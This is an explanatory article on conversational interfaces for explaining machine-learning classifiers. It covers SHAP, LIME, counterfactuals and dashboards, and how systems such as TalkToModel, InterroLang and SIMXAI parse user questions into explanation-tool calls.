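# Conversational explanation of classifier decisions with language models and explanation tools

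## What is there to explain about a classifier, and why ask in conversation?

Conversational explanation lets people find out why a machine-learning classifier gave a certain output by asking in ordinary language. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy", or patients into those with and without diabetes. Since 2022, researchers have built systems in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes a user's question, runs an explanation tool on the classifier and reports the result. The user can then ask follow-up questions. An explanation tool is a program that computes something about the classifier or its data, such as how much each fact about an applicant affected the output. The conversational layer is the software around the tool that interprets the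 user's words, picks the tool and phrases the reply.

Explanation tools predate conversational interfaces, and data scientists have used them for years through code or point-and-click screens. Each tool computes something fairly narrow. Adding a conversation doesn't expand the conclusions that the computation can support, so it helps to know what each tool computes and which questions it leaves unanswered.

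### A loan classifier and its outputs

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked people to judge loan applications with the help of a classifier. Their classifier is a good running example. Each applicant is one row of a table with eleven features, including income, loan amount and whether the applicant has a credit history. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past applicants. The trained model is a function $f$ that takes any row $x$ and returns a probability, say 0.9 for "creditworthy". A cut-off, often 0.5, turns the probability into a label.

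An explanation can concern the probability or the label, and a feature can affect one much more than the other. If a smaller income would lower an applicant's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, income matters a good deal to the probability but not to the label. For an applicant at 0.51, a trivial change could flip the label.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model classified a particular applicant as "not creditworthy". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features with great global importance may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, if hardly anyone asks for a very large loan, loan amount matters little across the whole table but may still decide the prediction for an applicant who does.

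The same paper gives a good example of why a classifier that seems to work still needs explaining. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of posts outside the training data correctly. The explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the collection that would not hold elsewhere, and the accuracy figure did not reveal this.

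### Dividing a prediction among the features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it moved a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes these scores with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

A simplified version of the loan classifier uses only two features, income and credit history, and gives one applicant a predicted probability of 0.9. If neither feature is known, the best estimate is the average prediction over all applicants, 0.3, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. If only income is known, the expected prediction is 0.5, and if only credit history is known, it is 0.6. SHAP has to account for the increase from 0.3 to 0.9, but each feature's contribution depends on which feature becomes known first.

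| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then credit history | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Credit history, then income | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. Income gets 0.25 and credit history gets 0.35, which add up to the 0.6 difference between the base value and the prediction. Alone, income adds 0.2 and credit history adds 0.3. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, and averaging splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only the two final scores cannot tell that the features interact.

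With more features the principle stays the same. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $f(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the base value and the scores sum to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

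Even eleven features have 2,048 subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample. It also has to fill in the unknown features, because most models cannot take a row with missing values. A common approach is to use values from other applicants and average the predictions, as if the features were independent. This can pair a tiny income with an enormous loan, a combination no real applicant has.

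SHAP shows which features account for a prediction, but not what would happen if a feature changed. The 0.25 for income is not the amount the prediction would fall if the applicant earned less. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets an income score of zero, however heavily the model weighs income, even though a pay cut could still lead to a rejection.

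LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, instead gets its attributions by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on each, and fits the model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is typically linear, with only a few features. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the classifier $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ weights the copies by their closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

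LIME addresses much the same question as SHAP, by approximating the classifier near one case with a linear model. It cannot show whether the same features would matter for the next patient. And if the classifier curves sharply even close to the case, no linear model will match it well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that such local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even with only one variable.

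### Changing the input

Wachter and colleagues proposed a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, for people affected by a decision. It describes a small change to the input that would change the prediction. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that they would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works.

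Finding such a change is a search problem. Given the applicant's row $x$ and a desired output $y'$, the program looks for a new row $x'$ that makes

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

as small as possible, and raises $\lambda$ until the prediction comes close enough to the target. The distance $d$ does much of the work. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes to all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, because this tends to leave most features alone. On a diabetes classifier with eight inputs, the search produced sentences such as one telling a patient that an insulin level of 154.3 would bring a risk score of 0.51. A careless distance produces nonsense. On data about law students, one early setting "explained" predictions with school grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4.

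The law-student data also show that a feature may matter to the model even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The model predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For two Black students, the counterfactuals that would produce an average prediction changed both exam score and race. For three white students, they changed only the exam score. A white student who read only her own explanation would find no mention of race and might wrongly conclude that it played no part. The method also has no model of cause and effect. It holds everything else constant, whereas a real rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 might come with a new job and a different address.

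In a what-if query, the user chooses a change to the input and the software recomputes the prediction. A counterfactual search does the reverse, starting from an output and finding an input that produces it. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a visual program, built at Google, in which the user selects a data point, edits its values and runs the model again. The answer is exact for the values entered, but it doesn't show which change would be enough to alter the decision, so an applicant who wants to know how much less to borrow has to keep guessing.

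An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve saves some of the guessing by repeating a what-if query along the whole range of a feature. It shows how the prediction for one case changes as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves because the partial dependence plot, an older global plot that is the average of all the ICE curves, can mislead. In the paper's simulated data, the outcome falls with a slope of −5 in one feature for about half the cases and rises with a slope of +5 for the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. For a model fitted to 1,000 such cases, the partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, although the individual curves rose or fell steeply.

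A loan applicant's ICE curve for loan amount would show roughly where the prediction crosses the cut-off. It would not show what happens if she both borrows less and earns more, and it may include combinations of values that were absent from the model's training data.

Each type of explanation has an explanation scope, the set of conclusions it can support. People misread explanations by drawing conclusions outside that scope, partly because "why was I refused?" and "what should I change?" sound like nearly the same question but require different computations.

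### What a dashboard shows and what it asks of its user

Before language models, the usual way to put several of these tools in front of a user was a dashboard: a point-and-click screen that offers them in tabs or panels. A widely used one is explainerdashboard, a free software library. A data scientist passes it a trained model and some test data, and a few lines of code produce a web page. According to explainerdashboard's *ExplainerTabs*, the default version has seven tabs:

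- feature importances over the whole data set
- statistics on the model's performance
- individual predictions, with a SHAP chart for the chosen case
- a what-if tab with editable values
- feature dependence, which plots SHAP values against a feature
- feature interactions
- the separate decision trees, for models that consist of many of them

The performance tab includes a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often cases of each true class received each label. A confusion is a recurring error in which the classifier gives members of one class the label of another. It appears in the matrix as a large count in a cell where the true class and the label differ.

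A trained user can scan all this information quickly, see every option in the menu, and know which computation each click runs. But the refused applicant's adviser wants to know what would get the loan approved, and none of the seven tabs searches for counterfactuals. She has to realise that the what-if tab is the closest substitute, find the applicant's row, and try values until the label flips. She might instead open the individual predictions, see a large negative bar next to "loan amount", and conclude that a slightly smaller loan would be approved, but that chart doesn't show how the prediction would change if the loan amount did.

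The makers of these dashboards often hoped to reach a broad public. One goal of explainerdashboard, according to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is to make models accessible to colleagues who are not data scientists. Wexler and colleagues at first had journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, but users had to bring a trained model and a data set, so the tool drew a more technical audience of computer science students, data scientists and product managers. Someone else can remove that barrier by preparing the dashboard in advance, as He and colleagues did for their loan study, with one tab for each of five explanation methods. They note that some users still cannot put what they need to know into words and then find the method that fits. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint about dashboards when they presented their own conversational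 system in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*.

### The questions people bring

The case for dialogue starts from the observation that an explanation answers a question, and people have many different questions about a classifier. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) used this idea to build a question bank. They listed the user questions that each existing explanation method could address, then added questions about a model's data, output and performance, which gave nine types of question. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matched each type with suitable tools. The table applies the scheme to the loan classifier.

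| Type | A question about the loan classifier | What can address it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did this applicant get "not creditworthy"? | SHAP, LIME |
| Why not | Why did she not get "creditworthy", as her brother did? | Counterfactuals, typical cases from the other class |
| What if | What if she asked for a smaller loan? | What-if query |
| How to be that | What is the least she could change to get the loan? | Counterfactuals |
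| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income drop without a refusal? | Rules or value ranges that guarantee the same label |
| How (global) | What does the classifier go by in general? | Overall feature importance, partial dependence plots |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy and related measures |
| Data | Which applicants were in the training data? | Documentation of the data set |
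| Output | What does the label mean for the bank's next step? | Documentation of the model |

Liao, Gruen and Miller then showed the question bank to 20 designers and user researchers at IBM who worked on AI products, and asked which questions their users had. Why and why not, which shared a card in the exercise, often ranked at the top, and such questions came up for every product. Performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised Liao and colleagues. One reason designers gave was that lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret. The group of what if, how to be that and how to still be this did not rank high either, and the designers recalled only three user questions of that sort. This does not prove that people have little use for counterfactuals, because few commercial products offered them at the time, and Liao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people's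 demands change once they know that a type of explanation exists.

Some of the interview findings are hard to accommodate on a fixed screen. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, had tried LIME. When it attributed a poor sales forecast for a pair of trousers to the boot cut, she asked, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, and the explanation tool can't take it into account unless they name it, which they can do in a conversation. The designers also reported questions that the original bank had missed, including requests to explain why the model used a certain feature and questions beginning "what do you mean by", both of which presuppose an earlier statement.

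These reports about users all come from designers at one company, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. The 2021 paper gets somewhat closer to the people who would use a classifier. Its team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital stays, and collected 54 questions, between three and twelve from each person. One participant, who had long experience with AI systems, asked first about the reasons for a patient's risk, then about what she could adjust in the patient's care and what had worked for similar patients. When the interviewer probed further, she asked about the algorithm and the population in the training data. Her questions covered five or six of the nine types.

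A single chart chosen in advance would have helped her with one or two of those questions. A dashboard might have helped with most of them, if she could translate each question into the right tab and settings. In a conversational system, the software does that translation instead of the user. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the software translates and whether the user notices its mistakes.

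### What practitioners said they wanted

The most direct evidence of demand comes from *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), which reports half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with models that diagnose disease, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approval. All had used local methods like LIME and SHAP in their work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method.

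All 26 interviewees valued getting some understanding of complex models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for a prediction and which against. But 24 disliked having no way to follow up on an explanation, 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about it, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. When the interviewers asked what other features explanations should have, 24 brought up some form of interactive dialogue without prompting.

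The respondents also had fairly definite ideas about how such a dialogue should work:

| Requirement | Respondents who agreed (of 26) |
|---|---|
| No need to learn or write commands | 24 |
| Replies describe how accurate the explanation is | 24 |
| The system keeps the context and allows follow-up questions | 23 |
| Replies come in real time | 21 |
| The system decides which explanation to run | 17 |

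Two of these items deserve more attention than the general enthusiasm. The wish for accuracy estimates reflects a complaint 24 respondents had about existing tools, that they could not tell whether an explanation was correct. Conversation alone does not help with this. If the SHAP values are wrong, a fluent sentence based on them will be wrong too, and may be easier to believe. Letting the system choose the method had the least support on the list, even though it would spare users from having to know the tools.

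The interviews record what practitioners wanted, but they don't show that conversation helps. The respondents already worked with explanation tools, so a loan applicant or a nurse who has never seen a SHAP chart may have different frustrations. They were also describing an imagined system that would understand their questions and answer correctly and immediately. To find out whether real systems leave people better informed, researchers have to have people use one and then test what they can do.

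## How can a question be translated into a program that explains the model?

Parsing turns a user's English question into an instruction that an explanation tool can run. The instruction specifies which rows of the table to use, which feature to change and by how much, and what to compute. In the first conversational systems built around language models, the language model usually did only the parsing, and ordinary software did the rest.

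In TalkToModel, for example, a language model translates the user's question into a short program. An execution engine runs the program on the classifier and its data, and templates turn the results into a reply. Slack and colleagues presented the system in 2022 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and later researchers have adapted it or used it for comparison.

### A small language for questions about a model

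TalkToModel's programs use a language that Slack and colleagues designed for the purpose. It has 24 operations, including these:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `filter` | Keeps only the rows that meet a condition, such as age above 20 |
| `change` | Raises, lowers or sets the value of a feature |
| `predict`, `likelihood` | Return the classifier's labels or probabilities |
| `explain`, `topk` | Compute feature importances, or list only the *k* most important features |
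| `cfe` | Searches for counterfactual explanations |
| `mistakes` | Looks for patterns in the classifier's errors |
| `statistic`, `count` | Summarise the data |
| `define` | Gives the meaning of a technical term |

For `explain`, the software chooses automatically among several versions of LIME and SHAP unless the user names a method.

A grammar specifies which arguments each operation accepts and how operations can combine. TalkToModel rebuilds part of the grammar for each dataset because every dataset has its own columns. If a table has only the columns age and income, a program can contain only those feature names. The grammar restricts category values, such as those in a "housing" column, in the same way. There are too many possible numbers to list in advance, so the software allows only those in the user's question, including numbers spelled as words.

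Slack and colleagues use a grammar rather than sorting each question into a fixed list of requests, because such a list would need a separate entry for every combination of operations and values. A grammar can express a question about women under 35 with a high body mass index (BMI) even if nobody thought of that group beforehand.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a table of patients has columns for sex, age and glucose, and a classifier predicts a disease. A doctor asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the likelihood of disease for men older than twenty. In the notation of Slack and colleagues, who use nearly the same example, the question becomes a set of nested operations:

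```
likelihood(
    change(
        and(filter(data, sex, male, =),
            filter(data, age, 20, >)),
        glucose, 10, decrease))
```

The software evaluates the program from the inside out. The two filters find the men and the patients over twenty. The `and` operation keeps the rows that meet both conditions. Then `change` subtracts ten from the glucose value in each of those rows, leaving the other columns unchanged, and `likelihood` runs the classifier on the altered rows. The program is a what-if query for a group instead of a single patient. To tell the doctor how much the likelihood changed, the software must also run the program without `change` to get the result for the same men with their real glucose values.

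Slack and colleagues found that the language model translated questions considerably better into something close to English, so they simplified the written form by removing these brackets and commas. A question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`.

Each operation has a reply template with gaps for the results, and if a program has several operations, their templates are joined together. In one conversation about diabetes, the user asked what the model predicted for patients over 30 and how the predictions would change if their BMI rose by 10. The reply named the group and gave the share of patients with each predicted label, first with the real values and then with the higher BMI. The share predicted to have diabetes rose from 53.2% to 69.9%.

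Suppose the doctor then asks another of the paper's example questions, "what if you instead increased glucose by ten for that group of men?" The question doesn't mention age or what to compute, and the language model receives only one sentence at a time. Slack and colleagues therefore added two operations that search the conversation. `previous_filter` retrieves the last filter, here men older than twenty, and `previous_operation` retrieves the last operation that was not a filter, here `likelihood`. The language model only has to combine these with a `change` operation for the glucose. If the last filter was itself a `previous_filter`, the software searches further back until it has recovered every condition, so a user can narrow down a group over several questions.

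A shorter follow-up, such as "what if you increased it?", is harder to translate. The two operations can still recover the group and the calculation, but no similar operation identifies which feature "it" refers to.

### Training the translator

A language model needs examples of questions with their correct programs to learn the translation. No such collection existed, and paying people to write one for every new dataset would be slow and expensive. Slack and colleagues instead wrote 687 templates with gaps in both the question and the program. For example, one template covers requests to explain the predictions on data where some numeric feature is greater than some value. Software fills the gaps with the dataset's feature names and values, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs. It uses only a few values for each gap, because templates with many gaps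 would otherwise dominate the training data.

Slack and colleagues used these pairs to fine-tune T5, a fairly small language model that converts one text into another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They also tried a quicker method, putting a handful of example pairs into the prompt of a larger model, GPT-J, without training it further. For each question, the software selected the examples with the most similar wording.

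Guided decoding prevents either model from writing something that isn't a valid program. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of any token the grammar forbids. After `filter age greater than`, for example, the model can only continue with a number from the user's question.

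This guarantees that the program is grammatical, but not that it means the same as the question. If the table had no column for sex, the grammar would have no way to express "men", but the language model would still have to produce a valid program. It might leave out the condition, and the doctor would get a correct calculation for everyone over twenty instead of only the men.

### How often the translation was right

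Slack and colleagues used three datasets, which concerned credit risk in Germany, diabetes, and reoffending by criminal defendants in the United States (the COMPAS data). For each dataset, they wrote 50 questions with their correct programs and asked crowdworkers to reword each question eight times. After they removed rewordings that changed the meaning, 146 to 200 questions per dataset remained. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly.

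| Share of questions translated correctly | German credit | COMPAS | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest T5, all questions | 63.5% | 66.4% | 76.8% |
| Largest T5, program structures seen in training | 74.6% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Largest T5, new combinations of operations | 44.6% | 24.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-J with examples in the prompt, best result | 40.0% | 42.5% | 44.7% |
| Copying the program of the most similar training question | 16.5% | 21.9% | 8.4% |

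The drop on new combinations matters most, because the main reason for using a grammar was to combine operations freely. The grammar can express these combinations, but even the best translator often failed to produce them. The COMPAS figure is rather uncertain, since it comes from only 29 questions, of which T5 got seven right.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. T5 and GPT-J date from around 2020 and 2021, and Slack and colleagues themselves suggested that larger models might do better with examples in the prompt. The scoring was also strict, and could mark a program wrong for a harmless difference such as the order of two filters. But every test question reworded one that the researchers had written, so the test shows little about requests they hadn't anticipated. In their later user study, the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages, but the participants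 were working through set questions that the system could answer.

To check whether the language covered what people want to know, Slack and colleagues went through Liao and colleagues' question bank, leaving out questions about the system's social setting, such as what results other people had got from using it. The grammar could express 30 of the 31 core questions that remained.

The programs cover the range of questions well, but some only partly answer the question asked. When a user asks why a case did not get another label, the program returns feature importances for that other label, although the user may want to know what would have had to be different. When a user asks how far a case could change and still get the same label, the program generates 100 counterfactuals and reports the smallest changes among them. These show roughly where the label flips, but a smaller change that the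 search missed might also flip it.

### Matching the question to a list

Other researchers did build systems around a fixed list, in which each item is an intent, a type of request the software can handle. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, used all 73 questions in the full version of Liao and colleagues' question bank. Their system, XAGENT, finds the listed question closest in meaning to the user's and runs the method assigned to it. For "why" and "why not" questions, XAGENT uses the same kinds of tool as Liao and colleagues' scheme. For questions about how far a value can move without changing the label, it uses Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same.

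People can phrase the same question in many ways, so Nguyen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write paraphrases of each listed question and asked seven annotators to judge whether they kept its meaning. They then trained a small neural network to match a new question to the list. Before matching, the software replaces feature and class names with placeholders. "How could I change only occupation to get a high income?" becomes a question about changing some feature to get some class, which has the same form for any dataset. This works only if the user writes the names exactly as they appear in the data.

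Nguyen and colleagues merged questions that had the same answer, which left 52 intents. The network chose the right intent for 72% of the phrasings in their tests. For the 14 intents that required an explanation method, it chose correctly 85% of the time. Without the paraphrases in training, these figures fell to 55% and 67%. These scores aren't comparable with TalkToModel's, because picking an intent from a list is easier than writing a program with every argument correct.

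If the network gives its best match a probability below 0.5, XAGENT asks the user to rephrase. Its designers left out the component that normally keeps track of a conversation and assumed that every question would contain all the information needed to choose a method.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, keeps some track of the conversation. It adapts TalkToModel to text classifiers, such as one that labels tweets as offensive or not. Here, a feature is a word or part of a word, so an attribution might pick out the insults in a tweet, and a counterfactual is a version of the text rewritten so that the label changes.

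Feldhus and colleagues' best translator added two small components to BERT, an older language model. One identifies the question's intent, and the other finds its slots, the details the operation needs, such as the tweet's number or how many words to list. They trained it on only 505 pairs of questions and programs, which they expanded by substituting different values. On questions people typed during a user study, it was completely right 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the dataset. GPT-Neo, a model more than twenty times larger, scored 67% to 73% with examples in its prompt.

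InterroLang stores the number of the last text the user discussed and interprets "it" or "this sample" as that text. If two intents both get high scores, InterroLang asks which one the user meant, and if a necessary detail is missing, it asks for that. TalkToModel's guided decoding has no built-in way to ask for clarification, since it always produces a grammatical program, even when the question is unclear.

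Better prompting later made this kind of parsing more accurate. In *CoXQL*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models on questions covering 31 intents. With guided decoding, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 matched the correct parse exactly 83.2% of the time. They also tried a two-step method, in which the model first chooses an operation and then sees detailed examples of it. On its own, this method scored only 68.1%, partly because the model put details in the wrong order or misnamed them. When software checked the output against the expected form, accuracy rose to 93.8%.

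Requests with several details remained difficult. For "Top 3 important features for id 3!", Wang and colleagues found no fully correct output among those they examined. With guided decoding, models tended to name an attribution method, such as LIME, when the user had not asked for one and the program should have used the default. The test also left out questions that combine several operations, the type on which TalkToModel had done worst.

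### What the fixed design buys and what it costs

The main benefit of all three designs is that their replies are predictable. A templated reply can contain only what the template's author wrote and what the tool returned, so the conversational layer can't invent a feature or a plausible reason. Wang and colleagues give this as the main reason for using a fixed set of intents, which they say allows a "maximally faithful conversation". Users can still get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, but TalkToModel's templates make that easier to notice because they repeat the group and the changes the software used.

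In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a mistake. A user asked TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" The second question didn't name a feature, and the software changed BMI to 105 while keeping glucose at 50. The program was grammatical, and the calculation may well have been right. A user who read the whole reply could have spotted the error, but one who looked only at the predicted label, which had changed to diabetes, would have formed a false belief about glucose.

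The other two systems failed more obviously. After XAGENT predicted that an applicant would not get a loan, the user asked "Why?", and the system replied that it wasn't sure it had understood. InterroLang correctly gave the prediction for one text, but when the user asked how to change "the instance" to get a different prediction, it replied that this was probably outside its expertise, even though counterfactuals are among its operations. Researchers presenting a replacement selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur. But several of the same researchers had built XAGENT and InterroLang, so they had little reason to make those systems look bad.

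Each new dataset also requires work. TalkToModel automates much of this by filling in existing templates, but someone still has to fine-tune a translator. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) offer separate translators for the credit, COMPAS and diabetes data on *TalkToModel*, the page that accompanies their code, and warn there that the system can't handle a model that classifies the sentiment of a text. Feldhus and colleagues had to write new operations and training questions to adapt the design to text.

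Some designers gave up part of the predictability to make the conversation more natural. In *XAgent* (2024), Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert added the language model Llama 2 to their earlier system. Llama 2 rewrites each template reply in more natural language. It is instructed not to add or omit anything, but unlike a template, an instruction can't guarantee this. Llama 2 also answers questions about terminology from its own knowledge, where Nguyen and colleagues say they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. The new version also has fewer dead ends. When it can't match a question, it offers the five closest questions it recognizes, and when a question doesn't name the feature, it asks which one the user means. Each dataset still needs its own file of templates.

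InterroLang has one operation that does not use the templates and instead shows a free-text reason that a language model wrote in advance. In the basic version, the language model receives the input and the classifier's label, and writes a justification without information about how the classifier reached that label.

Feldhus and colleagues also proposed a more thorough change for future work, which was to turn each operation into a function that a language model could call directly. A single model could then manage the whole conversation.

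## How do tool-calling language models choose the right explanation?

Tool calling replaces the fixed grammar with a list of functions described in ordinary English. For each function, a developer lists its name, purpose and arguments. A language model receives this list along with the user's message, and writes back the name of a function and a value for each argument. Other software then runs the function. Most current language models are already trained to do this with any function, whether it looks up the weather or computes SHAP values, so developers don't have to invent a query language or fine-tune a translator for each dataset.

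Tool-calling models usually lack the guarantee that guided decoding provided, so they can name a function that isn't on the list. They can also call a listed function when none fits the question.

### One turn in SIMXAI

Nguyen and colleagues designed SIMXAI to replace the conversational layers of TalkToModel, InterroLang and XAGENT but keep their explanation tools. SIMXAI needs only a language model and a set of function specifications. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had already trained to use tools, and did not train it further.

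SIMXAI has 11 functions. Nine of them correspond to the nine question types of Liao and colleagues, with names such as `explain_why_not` and `explain_what_if`. The other two return a prediction and describe the model. The specification for counterfactual explanations, shortened and reworded, looks like this:

```
explain_how_to_be_that(instance, target_label=None,
                       number_of_iterations=1)
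  Purpose: find the smallest change to a case that would
           produce another prediction
  instance: the case to change
  target_label: the prediction the user wants (optional)
  number_of_iterations: how many suggestions to produce
  Returns: changes, e.g. raise one feature by 0.2
```

The specification contains nothing about loans, patients or any particular feature, so it can stay the same across datasets. The developer only has to supply the code that does the computing.

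Suppose an adviser at a bank has asked for the prediction for applicant 12, and the reply was "not creditworthy". She then types, "What would she have to change?" SIMXAI handles this message in six steps:

1. **Decide whether to use a tool.** The language model receives the question, the conversation so far and the 11 specifications. It could answer "What is a counterfactual?" from its own knowledge, but this question is about the classifier, so it needs a tool.
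2. **Select a function.** The adviser wants to know which change would be enough, so `explain_how_to_be_that` fits. `explain_what_if` would fit if she had proposed a change herself.
3. **Fill in the arguments.** The message doesn't say who "she" is. The model takes applicant 12 from the previous question and "creditworthy" as the target.
4. **Look for anything missing.** If a required argument is still blank, SIMXAI searches the earlier conversation for it. If the search fails, it asks the user, adds her answer to the conversation and checks again.
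5. **Run the function.** Ordinary software searches for a counterfactual and might return a loan amount lower by 30.
6. **Reply.** The same language model puts this result into a sentence. No template restricts its wording, so it could also misstate the result.

Step 4 protects the user only if the specification requires the right arguments. `target_label` is optional, and if it is left blank, the function looks for any change that flips the prediction. With two classes, there is only one other label, but with three or more, the user may be told how to reach a class she didn't want, and nothing would prompt SIMXAI to ask which one she did want.

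The model receives the whole conversation, so it needs no special operations for follow-up questions. SIMXAI correctly changed a patient's glucose in the exchange where TalkToModel had changed her BMI instead. It also answered the questions on which XAGENT and InterroLang had failed, though Nguyen and colleagues had picked all three cases because the older systems failed on them.

The language model in SIMXAI matches the question to a type, such as "why" or "why not", but it doesn't choose between SHAP and LIME. The developer makes that choice when connecting `get_local_explanation` to a particular program. If the developer chooses a poor method, SIMXAI can select the right function every time and still give poor explanations.

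The 11 functions also can't handle a condition such as "men older than twenty", which TalkToModel's 24 operations can, so a question about a group would need an additional function. When Nguyen and colleagues connected SIMXAI to TalkToModel for a user study, they kept TalkToModel's own functions.

### How often SIMXAI selected the right function

Nguyen and colleagues tested function selection on single questions and on conversations of different lengths.

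| Test | Questions | Right function selected |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions from CoXQL and Compass | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations made from Compass | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about a sentiment classifier | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about heart-rate prediction | 31 | 96% |

*Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) introduces Compass, a collection of requests. In most earlier systems, users could only ask about stored cases by number. In Compass, users supply their own text, such as a film review, and the system has to separate it from the request. For the short conversations, Nguyen and colleagues grouped questions about the same text and replaced the repeated text with words like "it".

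The researchers conclude that earlier conversation helps the model work out what users want, because its scores rise with conversation length. The numbers are too small to show this. The model made only three mistakes in the short conversations, three in the sentiment conversations and about one in the heart-rate conversations. The questions also came from different sources. GPT-5.1 wrote all eight long conversations, and for some of them its prompt included SIMXAI's function specifications, which probably made the questions easier to match. Five members of the research group rated the realism of these conversations 3.75 out of 5 on average.

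The scores also count only the choice of function, so a call to `get_prediction` for the wrong patient would count as correct. Wang and colleagues had already reached 86.7% on CoXQL's own test questions while requiring every argument to be correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with worked examples in its prompt and software that checked its output. The test sets differ, so this doesn't show that the older approach is better, but there is no sign that tool calling made SIMXAI more accurate on single questions. Its advantages are that it needs much less preparation and can handle follow-ups.

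Selecting from a short list doesn't necessarily require a large language model. On Compass, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of BERT recognised the intent about as well as language models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and did better in Chinese, German and Telugu. But the BERT models had 1,089 training examples per language, while SIMXAI uses no training examples.

### Choosing in two steps

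*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate design that kept the written query language but dropped the fine-tuning. One language model interprets the user's request, performs the task and supplies the explanations, so the system explains the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. Its tasks include checking claims about COVID-19. The results are relevant here because they concern the translation of questions.

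LLMCheckup was the first system to use the two-step method from the CoXQL tests. The language model picks from simplified versions of all 21 operations, then fills in the details using two to seven worked examples. If a user asks for text 42's feature attributions by the integrated gradients method, the first step produces only `nlpattribute`, the operation for attributions. The second adds the text number and the method. Ordinary software then replaces any unknown operation with the most similar real one and deletes any text number that the user didn't mention.

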